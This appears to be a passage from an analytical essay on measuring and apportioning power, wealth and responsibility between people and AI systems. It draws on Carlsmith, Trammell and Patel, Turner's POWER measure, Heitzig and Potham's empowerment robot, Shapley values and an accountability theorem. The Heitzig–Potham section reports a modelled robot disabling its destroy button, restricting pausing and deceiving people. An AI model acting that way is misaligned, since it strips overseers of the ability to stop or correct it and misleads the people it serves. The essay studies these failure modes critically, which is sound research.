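| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 99% |

After 40 years, people are more than three times as rich as at the start but own less than 1% of total wealth. Giving the AI a smaller starting share would not delay this for long. If it began with 0.01% instead of 1%, it would match people's wealth in about 40 years instead of 20.

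These rates are only an illustration, and no one's resources can keep growing at 30% a year once land and energy run short. If people could invest in whatever was growing at 30%, their share would stay at 99%. Future shares therefore depend less on the initial division than on whether both sides can earn the same returns and are willing to do what that requires.

### Can restraint compete?

Joe Carlsmith argues that people with good values might be unwilling to do what competition requires. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), he assumes that people have solved alignment and that AI systems do all the work. Human workers could become uncompetitive while human values still directed the AI systems that replaced them, just as a parent's values direct a guard hired to protect a child. The harder question for him is whether good values are themselves a handicap.

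If the most effective strategy involves lying, exploitation or great suffering, competitors who refuse to use it might be at a disadvantage against those who are willing to. A competitor who stops to consider whether a plan is right could also lose to one who doesn't.

In Carlsmith's extreme case, agents with "locust-like" values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn up a galaxy if that let a spacecraft reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would object, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. But anyone who wanted to keep the galaxy could fall behind the locusts.

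He distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and can gain from a treaty. Locusts would not gain from a treaty to reduce waste, because they want the waste itself.

A small handicap would take a long time to matter. If people's 99 units grew at 29% a year and a less scrupulous rival's 1 unit grew at 30%, the rival would need almost 600 years to catch up. But Carlsmith is concerned with the very long run, and competition for galaxies could last much longer. The outcome would also depend on whether a powerful latecomer could seize territory others already held.

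One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. The 20% is a guess, because nobody has evidence from a comparable conflict.

The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locust-like agents, or to limit how fast anyone may expand. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could become tyrannical or stop all further progress. He still concludes that the best futures probably need to restrict competition a good deal, at least competition from locusts.

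### Would owning capital keep people influential?

Economists ask a nearer-term version of this question. Once AI does most of the work, people would earn little from wages, but they could still own companies, machines and land. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the argument that people would slowly lose economic power, says that a small fraction of people would by default keep assets that produce a large income.

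Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that shares of wealth would stop changing. If everyone has access to equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and no one can overtake the rich by working or founding a company.

But equal returns keep shares constant only if everyone also saves the same fraction of their income. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. If one reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half, their wealth grows at 9% and 5% a year. After 50 years, the first is about six and a half times as rich as the second.

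In their widely discussed essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would let such differences grow without limit. Until now, machines have needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital has lowered the return on capital and raised wages. If robots could run other robots, the return would no longer fall in this way. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were rich at the time of the transition, or their heirs, especially those who saved the most and invested for the highest long-run returns.

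Returns may not be equal either. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into such firms. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Humanity as a whole could therefore have a 99% share while most people owned almost nothing.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) challenges this claim and the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero. The prediction matters because wages could take a larger share of income if some important work still needed people, as Trammell and Patel accept. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) includes sovereign wealth funds, in which a state invests on its citizens'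 behalf, among the other remedies under discussion.

All these writers discuss how wealth would be divided among people. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people as a group would lose their share to AI systems. He compares people to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, then grew much faster than farmland. Much of the growth came from new firms that the landowners did not own, and the industrialists knew better than their landlords how much a site was worth.

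Beren thinks even a small loss in each round of investment would be enough to erode people's share. If they lose 1% of their share to AI systems each round, they keep 0.99ⁿ of it after n rounds, or about half after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents capture less than half of new value. If people kept only half their share each round, they would have less than 1% of their original share left after seven rounds.

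He calls it essentially impossible to keep control of a growing economy without capturing 100% of the value, but that holds only if nothing flows back. Suppose that in each round people lose 1% of their share but a tax returns 4% of the AI systems' share to them. People's share, h, settles where the two flows are equal:

0.01h = 0.04(1 − h)

h = 0.8

People would keep 80% indefinitely, as long as they could collect the tax. Beren himself expects their political power to outlast their economic power.

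The comparison with the aristocracy also depends on whether AI systems can own anything. An industrialist could keep the profits from a factory. Trammell and Patel assume that AI entrepreneurs would be property, so their owners would receive the profits, and new fortunes would no longer arise to displace old ones. If the law continued to treat AI systems as property and people could enforce that law, Beren's leak would be much smaller.

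Owners might still give up some of their share voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the human owner of a company run by AI systems might rationally give a successful system a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Each owner could gain from such a deal even though many similar deals would reduce people's combined share.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes what could happen if AI systems accumulate capital of their own. A relatively stagnant human economy would continue beside a booming and increasingly self-contained AI economy. Inequality among people could even fall, while their share of the whole economy would shrink, as in the growth table. The scenario requires AI systems to respect people's property.

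Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would happen if AIs had no such respect. In his model, even a far stronger AI that cares nothing for people may leave them part of what they produce. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. If the AI takes everything, they stop producing, so it gets 100 units once. If it takes 60 units each year, they keep producing. Taking 60 a year is better for an AI that values next year's goods at more than 40% of this year's. Thompson finds that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future.

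His argument gives reason to doubt that a powerful AI would necessarily ruin people, but it doesn't support the claim that they would keep their share. In the example, people keep 40% of their own output only because leaving it with them is useful to the AI. The AI would have less reason to do so if it could produce more by using their land and energy itself.

Even secure legal ownership may give people little say over what their capital does. Beren notes that investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and that those who own a little of everything have no strong reason to watch any one firm. AI managers could be faster and harder to follow. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that the highest market returns might come from pooling capital and delegating decisions to a few people or AI agents.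 Owners would then have to choose between delegating to protect their share of the wealth and keeping control over how it is used.

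## Is power a fixed total that can be shared out?

If an AI system's resources grow faster than people's, people can become richer while their share of total wealth shrinks to almost nothing. Whether they have lost power depends on what they want to do with their wealth. They can buy more houses and medicine than before, but they have lost nearly all their ability to outbid the AI for the same land. Weights that add up to 1 fit only the competition for land, because one party's weight can rise only if another's falls.

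### Measuring power by what a party could achieve

Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a formal measure of power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They write it in capitals, POWER, to distinguish it from the everyday word. In a simplified version, an agent chooses an action a, and its goal is a function r that gives each action a score:

POWER = the average, over all possible goals r, of the highest r(a) the agent could get

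Suppose a visitor to an office is equally likely to want tea, coffee, juice or water. Getting the right drink is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the kitchen has only tea, the visitor's POWER is 0.25. If the kitchen has tea, coffee and juice, the visitor's POWER is 0.75. POWER depends on which goals we consider possible, not on which drink the visitor actually wants. If tea were the only drink a visitor could want, POWER would be 1 in both kitchens.

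Power is useful for many goals, and some writers infer that many intelligent agents will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the use of this inference in arguments about dangerous AI, because showing that power would be useful does not show that agents will seek it. But if AI systems did seek power, it would matter a great deal whether they could gain it only at people's expense.

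Answering that requires extending the measure to several players. Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, did this by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is then the best result she could expect, averaged over her possible goals, if she changed only her own strategy. For example, a member of a project team has high POWER if her teammates do whatever she asks and low POWER if they sabotage her work.

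### When one party's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos proved a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' gains always add up to the same total, c:

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c

The two sides are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing her own strategy alone.

The game of matching pennies shows how the players' POWER can add up to more than the total payoff, c. Eve and Sam each put down a coin. Eve wins 1 if the coins match, Sam wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. If both predictably play heads, Eve wins every time and has a POWER of 1. Sam loses every time, but he could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, which is more than c.

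If they both toss their coins instead, neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever they do, and the sum is 1. More generally, if Sam plays heads with probability q, Eve's POWER is the larger of q and 1 − q, and Sam's depends on Eve's play in the same way:

| How they play | Eve's POWER | Sam's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both play heads 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
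| Eve always plays heads, Sam tosses his coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both toss their coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Playing better reduces an opponent's POWER without adding to one's own. When Sam switches from always playing heads to tossing his coin, his average winnings rise from 0 to 0.5. His POWER stays at 1, because it depends on how Eve plays. Eve's falls from 1 to 0.5, because she can no longer predict him.

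A player's POWER is at least what she actually gets, because she could always keep playing as she does now. The players' actual payoffs add up to c, so their POWERs add up to at least c. Any excess is the total they lose through their own mistakes. Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners who both make so many mistakes that either could win by playing well.

He calls the general idea power-scarcity. As players become more skilled, they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit, and power becomes more like a fixed total. Dividing it into shares makes sense for skilled players with opposed goals, such as those in the unit-sum games of Taylor's coalition argument. But at equilibrium POWER is what each player can expect to win, so it adds no new information about their shares.

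One commenter on the post thought the theorem only formalised the obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not found it obvious and had expected the sum to be constant however well people played. He also valued having a proof that used the same kind of measure as the work on single agents. After rereading the post, the commenter admitted missing that the measure holds the other players' strategies fixed, and became a little more interested. The theorem does follow almost immediately from the definition, but few people would guess that two players can each have all the POWER.

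Another commenter found it odd that total power is greatest when everyone plays badly. This is less odd if we distinguish power from control. Control requires getting results even if others resist, but Sam's POWER of 1 lasts only until Eve notices that he has switched to tails. Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this was not quite right.

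In matching pennies, each player can enforce an average of 0.5, so the two amounts add up to 1. With more players, even this stricter measure does not give shares of a fixed total. If three people divide £1 by majority vote, any two can leave the third with nothing, so nobody can be sure of getting anything. The amounts they can enforce add up to 0 rather than £1.

Turner also acknowledged that the measure does not cover the power a player gains by committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel has fewer options than before, but she forces the other to swerve.

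Turner later added a warning to the post that it treats reward functions as goals. Rewards shape an AI system's behaviour during training, but the system may not adopt them as its goal. Applying the theorem to real AI systems therefore requires separate evidence that their goals conflict with people's.

### When everyone can gain or lose power together

Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players get 1 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. If both toss their coins, each can expect 0.5 and the sum of their POWERs is 1. If they agree to play heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If somebody then triples the prize, the sum rises to 6, and nobody has lost anything at either step.

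Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, each has as much power as she could have. This is true if they coordinate well, but two players who toss their coins are also at an equilibrium, because neither can improve the result alone. Most real situations lie between identical and opposed goals. For example, a company and its AI agent may both benefit from higher sales while competing for the same computing time.

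Parties can also reduce the power they have over one another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, did this with AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They defined one agent's power over another as how much it could cut the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. During training, each agent maximised

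reward − λ × (others' power over it)

where λ is the weight given to avoiding dependence on others.

In a simple game, option X earns 3 but lets the other player cut this to 0, and option Y earns 2 whatever the other player does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so an agent prefers Y if λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained two agents to cook soup in a simulated kitchen. One could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each had a private pot, and they shared a more convenient one. The best plan without a penalty was for one agent to use the shared pot and the other its private pot, which made nine soups. But the agent using its private pot could spoil the soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made only eight soups but were safe from each other.

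With λ at 0.25, the better of two training methods reduced the reward from about 105 to 94 and the power each agent was exposed to from over 200 to about 80. In another version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The same method again lowered the reward to about 94, but cut each agent's exposure from over 100,000 on average to less than 140. Both agents gave up power over each other, and neither gained the power the other gave up. These figures come from only five training runs of each method and cover harm done in a single step, so a partner that misbehaved for longer could do more damage.

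### Giving an AI system the goal of increasing people's power

If total power can grow, an AI system could try to increase it, but its designers would still have to decide whose power to increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant trained to increase one simulated user's power could reduce the power of a bystander in the same environment.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an AI system should instead increase a combined measure of everyone's power. They revised the proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The system, which they call a robot, tries to make people able to achieve many different possible goals, without trying to learn which ones they have.

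The robot starts with a list of possible goals for each person. A goal is a set of situations that the person might want, such as being in a particular room. For each goal, the robot estimates the person's capability, C, which is roughly the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced a little for any delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how the robot and other people would behave. Her individual power is

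I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₘ²)

where m is the number of goals on the list. If she can achieve any one of eight goals for certain and none of the others, I is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Squaring the capabilities favours reliable options. A person who chooses between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If she chooses instead between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, she has four goals with a capability of 0.5 each, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

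The robot then combines the individual figures. It is easiest to see how if we write X for 2 to the power of I, which is a person's effective number of options. In the 2025 version, everyone's combined power is equivalent to

P = −log₂(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)

for n people. The smaller the sum in brackets, the greater the combined power. The formula gives much more importance to people with few options:

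| Change in one person's options | Reduction in the sum |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.25 |
| From 10 to 20 | 0.05 |
| From 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Suppose a robot can either give two people four options each, or give one of them a million options and the other only one. If each person's power is measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of their number of options), an equally weighted sum favours the unequal division, by about 20 bits to 4. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours the equal division, which scores −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1, while the unequal one scores about 0.

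The formula still allows some trading between people. Taking one option from someone who has 100 does not lower P if another person with 100 gains two, or if someone with 200 gains five. But reducing a person from two options to one adds 0.5 to the sum, and giving more options to any one other person who already has at least two cannot offset this.

However, gains for two other people can outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. If three people have two options each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If one of them loses an option and the others now have five each, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is lower, so the robot prefers it. The 2026 version therefore lets designers raise each X to a power ξ, which protects one person's last choice against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each. Protecting it against gains for eight billion people would require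 a ξ of about 33, and the result would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

The full objective also adds up power over time and gives higher scores to steady, predictable levels. The robot usually, but not always, picks the action with the best score, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. Maximising it completely could push those aspects to undesirable extremes.

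### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid with one person, one robot and a locked door. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This gave the person access to new squares without anyone having to lose access to any.

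The paper also analyses other cases mathematically. One result is that the robot would limit the number of options it offers people, because they make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. If β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or about six when β is 2. Those six options are worth about 2.1 options that she could choose without error, while a menu of 20 is worth only 1.6, hardly more than a menu of two.

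The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and slightly prefers quick results. In the 2026 version, her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm. Asking a second time would lower it slightly. The 2025 version had the robot ask twice because that version did not count the delay from the initial round of questions.

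The robot would also label its buttons and keep its promises about what each one does, because people can achieve more when they can predict what the robot will do.

Other results are less reassuring. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot allows pausing only if the chance that she pauses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. If its help added more to her power, it would allow less pausing. People who depend on the robot could therefore lose the ability to stop it, even though their measured power is high.

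The robot may also deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of achieving her goal. If one defects, she succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to defect does best by cooperating, so the robot makes each believe the other will defect. Both then cooperate, which gives the robot a better score than if they had known the truth and one had defected. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs. Without it, people can count as powerful under the measure even when they lack the accurate information that control requires.

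The preference for equality has exceptions. The robot divides resources equally if each extra unit adds no more bits than the one before. But suppose half of a resource gives a person only 0.25 bits and the whole of it gives 1 bit. An equal split makes the sum that the robot minimizes 2 × 2^(−0.25) ≈ 1.68. Giving everything to one person makes it 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is lower, so the robot does that instead.

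### What the measure depends on

All these results assume the robot has a correct model of the world and human behavior. If the model exaggerates what people can achieve, the robot will overestimate their power and have less reason to help. Heitzig and Potham call this wishful thinking and ask independent researchers to look for such failures. The locked-door and pause-button simulations each included only one person, so they did not test how the robot would balance different people's power.

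The list of goals also affects the result. Suppose a person can have tea or coffee, which gives her 1 bit. If the list counts tea with no sugar, one lump and so on up to seven lumps as separate goals, she has nine options and about 3.2 bits, although the kitchen is the same. A robot with this list could prefer buying sugar to unlocking a door. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But someone must still decide how finely to distinguish the states. This proposal replaces the utilitarian's choice of a scale for each person's utility with a choice about how to count goals.

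A critic could also object that trivial and vital goals count equally. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people actually have and gives those more weight. This would make its help more relevant but bring back the risk of misjudging what people want.

Their measure of individual power also leaves out what people can do only together. If 100 people can block a decision as a group but none can do so alone, the measure may not count this power. They suggest that one could also calculate the power of groups.

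Finally, the combined measure covers only people's power, so the robot can gain more than they do. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that control different parts of the world. Suppose each box has ten switches, and a person can read the labels on only four. The robot gives her those four, keeps the other six, and opens the next box. After five boxes, she has 20 switches and the robot has 30. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem, since her power has grown with every box. Their view is reasonable as long as every switch controls something different. If the robot's switches could override hers, she would keep her power only as long as the robot did not use them against her.

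## Can an outcome be apportioned among the agents that produced it?

Power concerns what parties could bring about. Once something has happened, people often want to know how much of it each party caused. Geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) uses two builders to explain why this question sometimes has no answer. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man makes the mortar and the other uses it to lay bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be a senseless way to work out how much each man contributed.

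If two bricklayers lay 700 and 300 bricks, removing either man's work only makes the wall smaller. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no wall without both of them. Lewontin concludes that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if the causes are completely independent.

He distinguishes this problem from finding out which of two possible causes was at work. An investigator may be able to establish whether a person or an AI agent sent a message. But if the agent wrote the message and the person chose who would receive it, both were causes, and it is a mistake to ask which was the real one.

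In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared a plant's growth with the motion of a particle under gravity and an electric force. The particle's acceleration is the sum of the accelerations that each force would produce by itself, so we can say how much each force contributed. A plant with genes but no water or light would not grow at all, so we cannot divide its height between genes and environment in the same way.

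This difficulty remains even when the effects of changes add up. If fertiliser makes every variety of a plant 10 cm taller, and one variety is always 5 cm taller than another, then switching to the taller variety and fertilising it adds 15 cm. But if the shorter variety grows to 100 cm without fertiliser, we still can't say how much of that height came from its genes.

Even with the office heating, only changes in temperature can be divided into definite shares. The settings give the staff a weight of 70%, so if they ask for 18 °C and the agent asks for 24 °C, the staff's part of the sum is 12.6 of the 19.8 °C, or 64%. In Fahrenheit, it is 45.1 of 67.6 °F, or 67%, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. But when only the staff change their request, the temperature moves by 70% of that change on either scale.

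### Shares of variation

Scientists often avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in a result is associated with variation in each cause. Suppose an AI agent drafts reports in an office and a reviewer clears some of them for publication. In March the reviewer clears half the drafts every week, while the agent writes 20 in some weeks and 60 in others. The office therefore publishes 10 or 30 reports a week, and all the variation comes from the agent.

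In April the agent writes 40 drafts every week, and the reviewer clears a quarter of them in some weeks and three quarters in others. The office again publishes 10 or 30 reports a week, but now all the variation comes from the reviewer, even though the two work together in the same way as before. Lewontin calls this kind of analysis local because its result depends on what happened to vary in a particular population at a particular time.

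Holding one cause constant can even increase the total variation. If the agent writes either 20 or 40 drafts a week, the reviewer clears either a quarter or three quarters of them, and all four combinations are equally common, the variance of the weekly total cleared is 87.5. If the agent instead writes 40 drafts every week, the variance rises to 100, because changes in the fraction cleared now always apply to 40 drafts.

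Lewontin mainly criticized a mistake about heritability, the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why inherited metabolic disorders can be treated. Similarly, a share of past variation in a company's results describes influence but can be a poor guide to power, because AI agents could account for all of that variation while a manager who had never intervened could still change the results completely.

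### When both agents are necessary, and when either is enough

Removing one party at a time also fails to divide an outcome into shares, as two small cases show. In the first, an AI agent makes a payment after a manager approves it. The payment would not have happened if the manager had refused or the agent had not acted. By this method, each accounts for 100% of the result, and the total is 200%.

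In the second case, two maintenance agents each send a command to delete the same database at the same moment, and either one alone would delete it. Taking away one agent's command changes nothing, so each agent accounts for 0% of the outcome, even though the database is gone.

The Shapley value, which the Shapley–Shubik index applies to votes, always gives shares that add up to 100%. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. With the payment, whoever joins second makes it possible. With the database, whoever joins first deletes it. Each party comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets one half in both cases:

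| | Payment (both necessary) | Database (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | not done | not done |
| Only one acts | not done | done |
| Both act | done | done |
| Lost by removing one party | 100% | 0% |
| Each party's Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf index also gives each party one half in both cases. But either party alone could have stopped the payment, whereas preventing the deletion would have required stopping both agents. An organisation that looked only at the Shapley values would not learn that it had two safeguards against the payment and none against the deletion.

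The shares also depend on how many agents do the work. If a payment needs the manager's approval and any one of k copies of an AI agent can make it, her Shapley value is k/(k + 1). She gets 1/2 with one copy and 10/11 with ten, although her part in the payment is the same. If the company instead splits the payment into ten necessary steps and gives each to a different agent, her value is 1/11. A company could therefore reduce its managers' apparent responsibility by dividing a task among more agents.

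The Shapley value is more useful for dividing something, such as a repair bill, than for deciding whom to supervise, which depends on who could have prevented the result. An equal split of the bill is reasonable if neither party can show that they contributed more.

### Responsibility gaps

People also disagree about who should answer for a result even when they know exactly what each party did. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system reallocates a hospital's ventilators against the rules its doctors set, and a patient then dies. The doctors did not make the decision, and the developers could not have foreseen that particular decision.

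The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can predict what a machine that learns will do, so perhaps nobody is responsible for what it does. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

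Peter Königs questions whether such gaps are a serious problem, and others who share his doubts think existing institutions can deal with the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard emphasises what people should do to correct matters afterwards, and Trystan Goetze proposes that people take responsibility on behalf of the systems they are involved with. Not all of these proposals require dividing responsibility into shares. For example, a hospital and a developer can each have the whole duty to stop a faulty system from being used again.

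### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic conditions. They model an AI agent's behaviour as a mixture:

policy = (1 − a) × human-aligned policy + a × the agent's own policy

Here a policy gives the probability of each possible action, and *a* measures how far the agent acts on its own. This resembles linear blending but combines probabilities instead of commands. A robot with two good routes around a pillar would take one of them at random instead of averaging them and hitting the pillar.

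A supervisor who knows what an agent believes may be able to predict it even when it acts on its own. The model therefore includes a second number, b, for how much of the agent's beliefs she cannot work out. The agent's compound autonomy is a × b, so if a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, its compound autonomy is 0.72.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In a hospital, a diagnostic system might inform a treatment system, whose recommendation goes to a doctor, whose corrections then change the next diagnosis. For outcomes that only the members of the loop affect, Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, or axioms:

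- Attributability: an agent bears responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share is no larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing its own action and what it had observed.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. The paper argues that nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because everyone's prediction has to pass through an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. With n members, the largest total that anyone can allocate is n(1 − A). The shares can add up to 1 only if

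n(1 − A) ≥ 1

A ≤ 1 − 1/n

With three members, the threshold is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. If A is 0.8, each member's share is at most 0.2, so the three shares add up to at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through other cases with three-member loops, using invented autonomy figures:

| System | Lowest autonomy | Most that anyone can allocate | Share left over |
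|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 2.475 | none |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | none |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |

An organisation above the threshold must either reduce the agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or drop the first two axioms, for example by blaming a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that audits and explanations help only if they make the agents more predictable. If better explanations reduced A from 0.8 to 0.6, each of the three members could bear up to 0.4, and full allocation would again be possible.

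### How much the theorem proves

The core of the proof is simple arithmetic. Each agent's share is capped at what that agent could foresee, but the shares must also add up to 1. These requirements can conflict, just as three people cannot fill a one-litre jug if each may pour in only 200 ml. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

The cap is hard to defend, because it treats foreseeing a risk as if it were foreseeing the event. Suppose a drunk driver knows that she has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian, and she hits one. Under the cap, her share of the responsibility could be at most 0.1%. Almost all of the responsibility would be left over, even though no AI system or feedback loop was involved. Most people would say that she is responsible precisely because she knew about the risk and drove anyway.

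The threshold also rises with the number of members in the loop. At an autonomy of 0.8, each member's share is capped at 0.2, so three members leave 0.4 unassigned, while five can just reach 1. A company could thus meet the conditions by adding two reviewers, even if nobody could predict the agents any better than before.

The limit of 1 − A on everyone's foresight is doubtful too. People can often predict a system without knowing what goes on inside it. If an AI agent has approved 99 of the last 100 invoices, a clerk who doesn't know why can still put the probability that it approves the next one at about 0.99. The paper's appendix starts from an inequality that includes how common an outcome is, but the final limit leaves this out.

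Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the completeness axiom partly by citing a legal rule under which each of several defendants may have to pay for the whole of an indivisible harm. But that rule seems to be evidence against the axiom, because it lets the defendants' liabilities add up to more than 100% so that the victim has someone to claim from.

They also appeal to a legal test under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each command to delete the database passes this test, because it would have been sufficient without the other. The test is useful because it counts both agents as causes, but it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

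Relaxing completeness so that the shares need only add up to g, which is less than 1, changes the threshold to 1 − g/n. With three members and g at 0.6, the threshold is 0.8, the same as the autonomy in the first example. An organisation that could accept leaving 40% unassigned would therefore avoid the contradiction.

The claim that responsibility can always be fully divided below the threshold is also weaker than it looks. A cap only limits how large a share can be, and the actual probabilities could be much lower. To show that they add up to at least 1, Tibebu and Shemtaga rely heavily on the assumption that the agents' causal contributions together account for the whole outcome.

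They say that a system without feedback is governable at any level of autonomy because the problem of non-additive effects does not arise. But the manager approved the payment before the agent made it, with no feedback, and each still accounted for 100% of the result. Their method would divide the responsibility in half if both parties could fully foresee the payment, but that split would hide the same difference as the Shapley value does.

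The computer experiments do not settle these doubts. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 systems with random autonomy levels and random connections, and calculated how much responsibility was left over in each. The amount was always zero below the threshold and positive above it, as it had to be, because they calculated it with the formula from the theorem. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency, and say that the next step is to measure autonomy in real systems.

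For the cases that fail, Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups of agents, possibly with Shapley values. In a three-member loop where everyone was necessary, each member would get 1/3, which is above the cap of 0.2, so Shapley values would avoid the contradiction by giving up the foreseeability axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga also note that the impossibility disappears in traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics if a group as a whole can be responsible. The theorem is therefore a reason to look beyond individual shares, but it does not show that nobody can be held accountable for what autonomous systems do.

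### Intelligence spread across a network

The same difficulty applies to capability. People often imagine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, as a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a different route to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's). In their "patchwork" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a group of more limited agents that combine complementary skills. A superintelligence could arise in the same way.

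Testing agents one at a time could miss an ability that they have only as a group. Suppose a task requires five skills, and each of 50 agents has one of them, with ten agents per skill. Every agent would fail the task if tested alone. Removing any one agent from the group would make no difference, because nine others have the same skill. By either measure, each agent contributes 0%, even though the group can do the task.

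Since the agents play equivalent roles, the Shapley value gives each 1/50, or 2%. Someone trying to limit the group can't add up these weights to predict how much ability it would lose if some agents were shut down, because that depends on which agents remain. If she shut down nine agents of each kind, she would remove 90% of the total weight, but the remaining five agents could still do the task. Shutting down just the ten agents with one particular skill, who hold 20% of the weight, would leave 40 agents unable to do it.

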